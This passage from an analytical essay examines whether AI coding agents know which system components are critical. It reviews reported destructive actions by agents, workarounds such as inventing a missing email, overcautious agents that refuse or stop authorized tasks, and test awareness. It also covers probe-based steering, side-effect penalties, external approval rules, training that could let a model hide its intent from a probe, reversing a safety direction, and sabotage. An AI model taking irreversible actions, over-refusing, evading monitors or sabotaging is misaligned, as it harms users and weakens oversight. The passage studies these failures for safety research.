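A feature for rule-breaking should distinguish the rows, and one for criticality should distinguish the columns. Anthropic's destructive cases all belong in the bottom row, and the white-box study doesn't sort them by how much the system lost. A feature active in all of them could therefore track only rule-breaking.

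An episode from the model's training suggests that some features respond to broken rules even when nothing of value is at stake. The agent had to delete some files as part of a code change, but a bug left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. This did no harm, since the files were meant to be removed. Yet while the agent considered it, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic interprets this as the model representing itself as violating a restriction implied by the missing tool. This is only one case, and the label may be wrong, but a feature for criticality shouldn't have been active there.

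The emotion and persona vectors are even less specific. A "cautious" agent may check more before every command, including harmless ones. Steering towards caution reduced destructive actions, but the published results don't include its effect on useful work. If it reduced both by the same proportion, the model would have become more hesitant but no better at distinguishing a spare copy from the only one left.

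Anthropic could test the risk features by adapting the two-database test to a session that ends just before a deletion. Two versions of the session would differ only in which database the standby server copies. If the "unsafe and risky code" feature were more active when the database about to be deleted has no copy, it would contain some information about the consequences of the loss. If it were equally active in both versions, it would be responding to the command or the missing permission.

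### How often it happens

Anthropic tested the final version of Mythos Preview for destructive actions in a simulated production system. The agent takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. It is under time pressure and can't ask anyone for guidance, so a destructive shortcut is tempting. Another language model simulates the results of its commands, so nothing real can break. Mythos Preview acted destructively 0.3% of the time, and judges rated it ineffective another 0.5% of the time, for example because it gave up without looking for a safe alternative. Both figures were the lowest of the five models tested, which included an early version of Mythos Preview.

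Counting ineffective runs matters because an agent that refuses every task would never destroy anything. The low score suggests that the final model didn't become safer just by giving up on tasks.

A simulation may still make a model look safer than it is, because the model may recognize that it is being tested. In a different set of simulated tests, Anthropic found signs of this in 7.6% of the model's turns, and in most of those turns the model didn't mention being tested. In real coding sessions, Anthropic found such signs in only 7 of about 2,700 turns. The simulated tests also cover different, higher-stakes subjects, so the comparison doesn't show how much the 0.3% would change.

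Anthropic also had Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, continue real sessions that had been cut off just before a destructive action. Mythos Preview was less destructive, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the sessions. Both models took a destructive action in fewer than half of their continuations.

The low rate is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of taking a destructive action at each of 1,000 similar points. It will take one at about 50 of them, and researchers collect those 50. When the model continues from those points again, its chance is still 5%. A low rate in this test therefore suggests that many of the original destructive actions were partly due to chance, and that the same situations usually end without one.

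### The later Claude models

The June system card used a more thorough version of the same test. The models could take up to eight actions after the cut, because a destructive command might come later than the first action. In earlier trials, fewer than 2% of continuations had their first destructive command after the eighth action. The simulation returned the original files when an agent read them, and Claude Opus 4.7 generated the results of other commands from a detailed description of the session. To reduce the bias in favor of models that hadn't produced the transcripts, the researchers averaged the results over sessions from several Mythos and Opus versions.

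Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to act destructively, and that both were more likely to do so than Claude Opus 4.8. The damage Mythos 5 caused tended to be wider, for example when it changed a shared database where another model would have changed only local code. It was also somewhat more likely to go beyond the user's request. Such behavior was still rare, and Anthropic flagged 1–2% of sessions.

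At that rate, 10,000 sessions a day would include 100 to 200 flagged ones. But the flag covers minor violations as well as lost databases, so this isn't a rate of serious damage. Comparing it with the 0.3% from April also can't show that the models got worse, because the April figure came from a simulation built to tempt the model, while this rate came from the company's own coding sessions.

The June test also scored the scope of each destructive action's impact from 0 to 10. This is the closest measurement to criticality in these cards, but it isn't the same, because a shared database may have a copy that can take over at once, while a file on one laptop may be the only record of a year's work. Researchers could still use the scores as labels to train a probe on the hidden state just before each destructive command, then test whether the probe predicts the impact better than a classifier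 that reads only the command.

In a separate test, Mythos 5 faced impossible tasks on a simulated computer, such as forwarding an email that didn't exist. The right response was to report the problem, but an overeager agent might write the missing email itself and send it. Mythos 5 took this kind of workaround slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, though instructions against it still reduced this behavior. Inventing an email destroys nothing, but the failure in both tests is that the agent works around an obstacle when it should ask.

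Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. Anthropic had also extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents. The model may have become better at recognizing what a system needs, or it may just ask more often before doing anything permanent.

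Anthropic's overall risk ratings don't help to decide between these, because they concern much larger harms. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as very low for Mythos 5, and later rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. The later wording is slightly less favorable, even though Opus 5.5 was less prone to irreversible actions.

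The same applies to the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as one underlying model with different safeguards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agreed that their misalignment risk remains low. That rating might not change even if an agent deleted a small company's only database.

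## Could knowing what is critical make a model cautious?

Steering towards caution made Mythos Preview less destructive, but it may also have made the model hesitate over harmless commands. An agent that knew which components a system needs could pause before the few deletions that would harm the system and carry out the rest without hesitating. This is the hoped-for benefit of intrinsic caution, a model's tendency, based on its own assessment rather than an outside rule or filter, to pause, check or ask before harming a needed component.

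### Four links

Suppose an agent is clearing unused files from the web shop and is about to delete the key store K. For intrinsic caution to save K, four things have to happen:

1. The model represents that orders would stop without K.
2. This representation is active when the model chooses its next command.
3. The model weighs it against finishing the cleanup.
4. The result is a pause, a check or a question.

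If each link held 90% of the time when the ones before it held, the whole chain would hold only 66% of the time.

The first link fails if the model never works out the consequence, for example because K has only one connection and looks minor. The second can fail even when the model's hidden states contain the information. Chen and colleagues could often read a program's answer from a hidden state many layers before the model could use it. An agent may also have read about K an hour earlier, and the hidden states from that point may not affect the command it is writing now.

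The third link may have failed in Mythos Preview, since its risk features were active while it went ahead with the bad action, and moderately strengthening one of them sometimes made that action more common. The fourth link failed with Ash, which asked the wrong person before resetting its owner's mail setup.

Better knowledge of what is critical directly repairs only the first link.

### What a question is worth

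Let p be the chance that someone needs a component, L the loss if it goes, and c the cost of asking a person first. Deleting at once has an expected cost of p × L. If the person always answers correctly, asking costs c, so it is worth asking when

p > c / L

Suppose deleting a needed component causes a loss L of $50,000, and asking somebody first costs $10 of their time. If p is the probability that the component is needed, asking has a lower expected cost than deleting immediately whenever p is above 1 in 5,000. The agent could also look up what uses the component. If the lookup costs 10 cents and reveals a needed component 90% of the time, the expected cost of looking first, then deleting if nothing is found, is $0.10 + 0.1 × p × L.

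| Chance that the component is needed | Delete at once | Look it up | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.05 | $0.11 | $10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5 | $0.60 | $10 |
| 1 in 100 | $500 | $50.10 | $10 |

Each option is the cheapest in one row, so an agent that gives the loss the right weight can still be reckless if its estimate of p is wrong. If the true chance is 1 in 100 and the agent estimates one in a million, it deletes immediately, which saves $10 but loses $500 on average.

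The estimate also shows the difference between useful caution and general hesitation. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 deletions, one of which would destroy something needed. If it can't tell which one, its cheapest policy is to look up all 1,000, at an expected cost of $5,100. If it could, it would need to ask only one question, for $10.

### Knowing better and acting anyway

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents refrain from changing code that needs no fix. Their benchmark, FixedBench, consists of 200 real bug reports for code that already contains the fix. Agents may add tests or comments but should otherwise leave the code alone. Agents built on five models from late 2025 and early 2026 edited the code anyway in 35–65% of cases.

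An unnecessary edit is rarely a disaster, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how far knowledge and restraint can come apart:

| Instruction | Realized the bug was fixed | Left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or, if it is gone, change nothing | 81.0% | 80.5% |

Telling the model to reproduce the bug made it detect more often that the bug was gone, but rarely increased restraint. Restraint increased when the prompt presented making no changes as an acceptable result. The detection figures are approximate because another model judged detection from the agents' commands and outputs. In GPT-5.4 mini, raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest had no significant effect.

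Gloaguen and colleagues also tested the better prompt on code that contained a failed attempt at a fix, where the agent should have kept working. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left this code alone in 70.7% of cases when given only the bug report, and in 81.3% when the prompt also offered the option to change nothing. That is about as often as it left working code alone, so the prompt seems to have made the model more passive without helping it distinguish failed fixes from working code. The failed fixes may have been unusually hard to spot, though. On bugs that nobody had tried to fix, the prompt did no measurable harm.

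Other agents stop too often. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested seven models on 120 situations in which an agent should stop, and on 24 matched situations in which the user had supplied whatever was missing, such as an approval. Without safety instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped in 62% of the situations where it should have, but completed only 7 of the 24 authorized tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, stopped in 51% and completed 22. Adding a safety policy to the prompt cut GPT-4o's completed tasks from 19 to 1, because the model kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given.

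Needless questions waste people's time, and people who get a lot of them may start approving everything without reading it. A criticality probe would make this worse if it raised as many false alarms as the probe for household dangers.

### Steering with a risk probe

One way to strengthen the middle links is to detect risk in a model's hidden states during a task and intervene immediately. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent MechSuits* for agents that work through the command line, using three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

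Before each command, a linear probe reads the hidden state of the last token at one middle layer. If the probe flags the step, the system adds the same amount to ten numbers in the hidden state at every token. These are the ten that best separate harmful from harmless steps, according to the probe's weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a separate language model, tries about eight amounts, scores the resulting commands for safety and usefulness, and picks the best one.

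| Average over three models | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action at a harmful step | 86.0% | 13.4% |
| Garbled or cut-off output at those steps | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| Benign tasks completed | 100% | 93.4% |

The last row counts only tasks that the unprotected agent could complete, so its first figure is 100% by definition. A loss of about one task in fifteen might be acceptable for an agent with access to a live database. The garbled output is a bigger concern, and some of the fall in harmful actions may come from agents that had become too incoherent to do damage.

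The probe's direction also doesn't account for the whole reduction in harmful actions. Steering the Qwen model in a random direction cut them from 91% to 30%, while steering in the probe's direction cut them to 4%. DeepSeek was still choosing among the outputs in the random condition, so part of the reduction may come from DeepSeek selecting the safest of several attempts rather than from Qwen's intrinsic caution.

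More importantly for criticality, the probe learned to detect attacks. Luo and colleagues labeled a step harmful if it carried out part of a malicious task, and labeled every step of a benign task safe. The deletion at PocketOS happened during a routine task, so it would have been labeled safe. The probe also did not react reliably when the malicious instruction came from something the agent read rather than from the user.

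A version for criticality would need a probe trained on honest mistakes, using pairs of sessions that differ only in whether another component can take over. It might not need steering. When the probe fired, the system could make the agent list whatever depends on the component before continuing, which would avoid the garbled output from steering.

### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, worked on a similar problem before language models became agents. An agent with a reward for crossing a room will break a vase on the shortest path if nobody has told it that vases matter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the reward:

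total reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the state after the agent acts, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how much worse s is than s′, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase but still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because it would get no reward otherwise.

Their measure uses reachability. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent can get from x to y without delay, and lower if this takes longer or may be impossible. Relative reachability is then

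d(s; s′) = average over all states z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

This is the average loss of access to other states, so breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on the baseline s′. If s′ is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it should leave alone, such as a customer eating sushi from a conveyor belt. If s′ is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt, where it will break. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

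Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could achieve goal i after taking action a, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose the goals for the web shop are taking orders, serving pages quickly and keeping records, and each has a value of 10 if the agent does nothing. Deleting the cache lowers the value for serving pages quickly to 8, and deleting the key store lowers the value for taking orders to 0. With λ = 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, the penalty is 0.67 × 2/30 = 0.04 for deleting the cache and 0.67 × 10/30 = 0.22 for deleting the key store. If freeing the disk space adds 0.1 to the reward in either case, the agent deletes the cache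 and keeps the key store.

This is close to measuring criticality for many choices of F at once, so nobody has to decide in advance which function matters. In simple grid worlds, five random goals were enough to make the agent careful. The formula counts gains as well as losses because an agent that disabled its off switch would become better able to achieve most goals.

This penalty differs from criticality in two ways, however. Q is calculated as if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, so damage it could repair lowers Q only slightly, whereas criticality measures the loss before any repair. The second difference, raised in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), is that the penalty protects the agent's own options. If an agent could never use another team's database, deleting it would barely change what the agent can achieve.

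A third approach, reversibility-aware learning, dates from 2021. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), the agent uses the order of its observations to learn which actions it can reverse. If it can move freely between two states, each has about an even chance of coming first in a run that contains both. If it can't, one state always comes first, as an intact vase does before a broken one. But when an order never reverses in the data, the reason may only be that nobody tried to reverse it.

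None of these methods transfers easily to a language model that runs a company's servers, because nobody can list all the possible states of such a system or learn Q for every goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the form of the attainable-utility penalty but replaced each Q with a score from an overseer, such as a smaller language model. The system compares the scores for each proposed action with those for a safe default, adds up the differences, and subtracts λ times the total from the action's usefulness. After each step it updates λ:

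new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

where α is the rate of violations that people are willing to accept and η is the step size. In a text adventure game, this cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps with about the same reward. In a coding test with an agent that sometimes had orders to plant security flaws, the system kept the rate of flawed code close to the target but solved fewer tasks.

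This penalty rises only after damage has happened. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a full violation raises λ by 0.095 and each safe step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe steps undo the increase. That may be fine for small lies in a game, but a company may have only one production database to lose. Overman and Bayati say the method doesn't suit very rare catastrophes.

### Training a model to ask

Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models directly to ask before doing something irreversible. Each tool in their simulated office is labeled by whether it computes something, reads data, writes data or does something destructive. Tools that send emails or make payments count as destructive because those actions can't be undone. Before using a destructive tool, the agent has to propose the action and wait for the user to confirm.

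The original Qwen3-4B made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 office tasks. After training on examples of correct behavior, it made none. The improvement didn't carry over to an online shop with unfamiliar tools, where the original model made 7 such calls in 547 tasks and the trained versions made 24 to 37. When the task was to buy an item, the trained versions paid without asking about half the time or more.

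So the training made the model less careful with tools it hadn't seen, probably because it had tied the habit to particular tool names. Showing the effect labels during training and varying the tool names lowered the count only from 24 to 19. The trained models also never asked which of two people with the same name the user meant, and one version invited the wrong person to 22 of 45 meetings. The database deletions involved the same misidentification problem, which a rule about destructive tools doesn't address.

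This training had the model imitate good examples and did not reward it for checking. Training with a reward could use pairs of sessions that differ only in whether a component has a working backup. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for handling a deletion correctly, loses 0.2 for each question and loses 10 for destroying something needed. Over one pair, never asking scores 1 − 10 = −9, always asking scores 1.6, and asking only when there is no backup scores 1.8. The last two scores are so close that training might produce an agent that always asks. Raising the penalty for a question to 0.5 would change them to 1.0 and 1.5, which widens the gap.

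### Rules outside the model

A company can also put the decision in software between the model and its tools. One reason is that models change quickly. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) argues that companies replace an agent's model within months, so a guarantee about one model soon becomes obsolete. A probe has the same problem, because it needs retraining for each new model.

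Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose sorting tool calls into five reversibility classes. R0 covers calls that only read. R1 covers changes the agent can undo exactly, and R2 covers those it can undo except for a small, acceptable difference. R3 and R4 cover more serious cases, and R4 includes calls that send information to outsiders and any call the system doesn't recognize. The software prompts a person before running any call in R2 or above.

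The paper classified 536 tools, but deciding what counts as reversible was hard. When one author reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 matched the original list and 67 were stricter. In a replay of recorded sessions, the rules would have stopped all 29 attacks that could be traced to a particular action, while a simple rule about reading and writing would have stopped 18. The rules caught the other 11 because they treated web requests as possible leaks. They didn't reduce interruptions compared with the simple rule, as both asked for approval about 1.6 times per harmless session.

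Existing coding agents combine several kinds of rules. OpenDev, an open-source agent that Bui (2026) describes in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, uses written safety instructions, limits on which tools are available, approval settings, a list of dangerous command patterns, and scripts that users can add to block a tool. Other checks look for errors in the command itself. The check in Althoubi's *Look Before You Leap* (2026) catches 95.8% of invalid shell commands and wrongly flags 10% of valid ones. It wouldn't have helped PocketOS, where the command was valid and worked as designed.

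Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's approach, informed abstention, specifies when an agent should stop and what it should do next. Three gaps justify a pause:

- Required information is missing, such as which of two employees should get a bonus.
- The agent can't confirm the current state, such as whether the last step worked.
- Nobody has approved this particular high-impact action.

The software blocks the next call and reports what is missing. The agent then asks for the missing item, makes one limited check or hands the task to a person. With these checks, all seven models stopped in 87.5–91% of the hazardous cases and completed 75–92% of the authorized tasks. Opus 4.6 completed 19 authorized tasks, up from 7, so an outside rule can reduce needless stops as well as dangerous actions. There were only 24 authorized tasks, however, so each one changes the completion rate by about four percentage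 points.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that a written policy should decide which actions are high-impact, because a model can misjudge them or be tricked by an attacker. Such a policy works well for actions that are nearly always serious. A rule that every volume deletion needs approval would probably have saved PocketOS's database, whatever the agent believed about it.

But a fixed list can't account for importance that depends on the rest of the system. In the web shop, the agent can remove W1 without harm, but running the same command on W2 afterward stops every order. Both calls have the same reversibility class. If that class requires approval, the agent has to ask needlessly before removing W1, but without the requirement it can cause the outage. Reversibility also depends on circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a file from a saved copy can erase work that a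 colleague has added since.

Software could handle W2 by counting the running servers before each removal, but that only works for dependencies someone has recorded in a form the software can check. If a comment in an old script says that a log file holds the only record of payments, a model that has just read the comment may be the only safeguard that has this information. Intrinsic caution would help most in such cases, even if fixed rules handle the rest.

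### Spoiled probes and sabotage

If a developer trains a model against a good criticality probe, for instance by penalizing any command the probe flags, the model could learn to avoid dangerous deletions, or it could change its hidden states so that the probe no longer detects them. If the network stores the same fact twice, as in Jiang's example, training might only need to change the copy that the probe reads, while the rest of the network goes on using the other. The probe would then flag fewer commands while the agent deleted as much as before. It would be safer to use the probe only for monitoring, and to fit new probes from time to time to check whether the information has moved.

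A more basic problem is that knowing what is critical also helps with sabotage. Suppose 10 of a system's 1,000 components are critical. An agent that knows which 10 they are can safely clean up the other 990. But an agent trying to cause an outage could use the same knowledge to hit a critical component every time, instead of 1% of the time by choosing at random.

Representing which components are critical does not by itself give a model a motive to be careful. In the expected-harm rule from the database deletions, w stood for how much an agent cares about a loss. A saboteur has a negative w, so a larger loss makes the deletion more attractive. Better estimates of the loss and its likelihood therefore make a saboteur more effective, even though they make a careful agent more careful.

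Steering can also remove caution as well as add it. When Luo and colleagues reversed their safety direction at 16 points where the Llama agent had refused a malicious task, the agent carried out harmful actions at all 16. This direction concerns refusal more than knowledge of what is critical, but anyone who can change a model's hidden states can use such a direction for either purpose.

The deletions described earlier look more like mistakes than sabotage, so knowing better what was critical would probably have helped in several of them. Developers could check the sign of w by giving an agent the same deletion task several times and changing only how much the system would lose. As the loss grows, a careful agent should become less willing to delete and a saboteur more willing, unless the saboteur suspects a test. Limiting the agent's permissions works whatever the sign of w, since an agent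 without permission to delete the key store can't delete it by mistake or on purpose.
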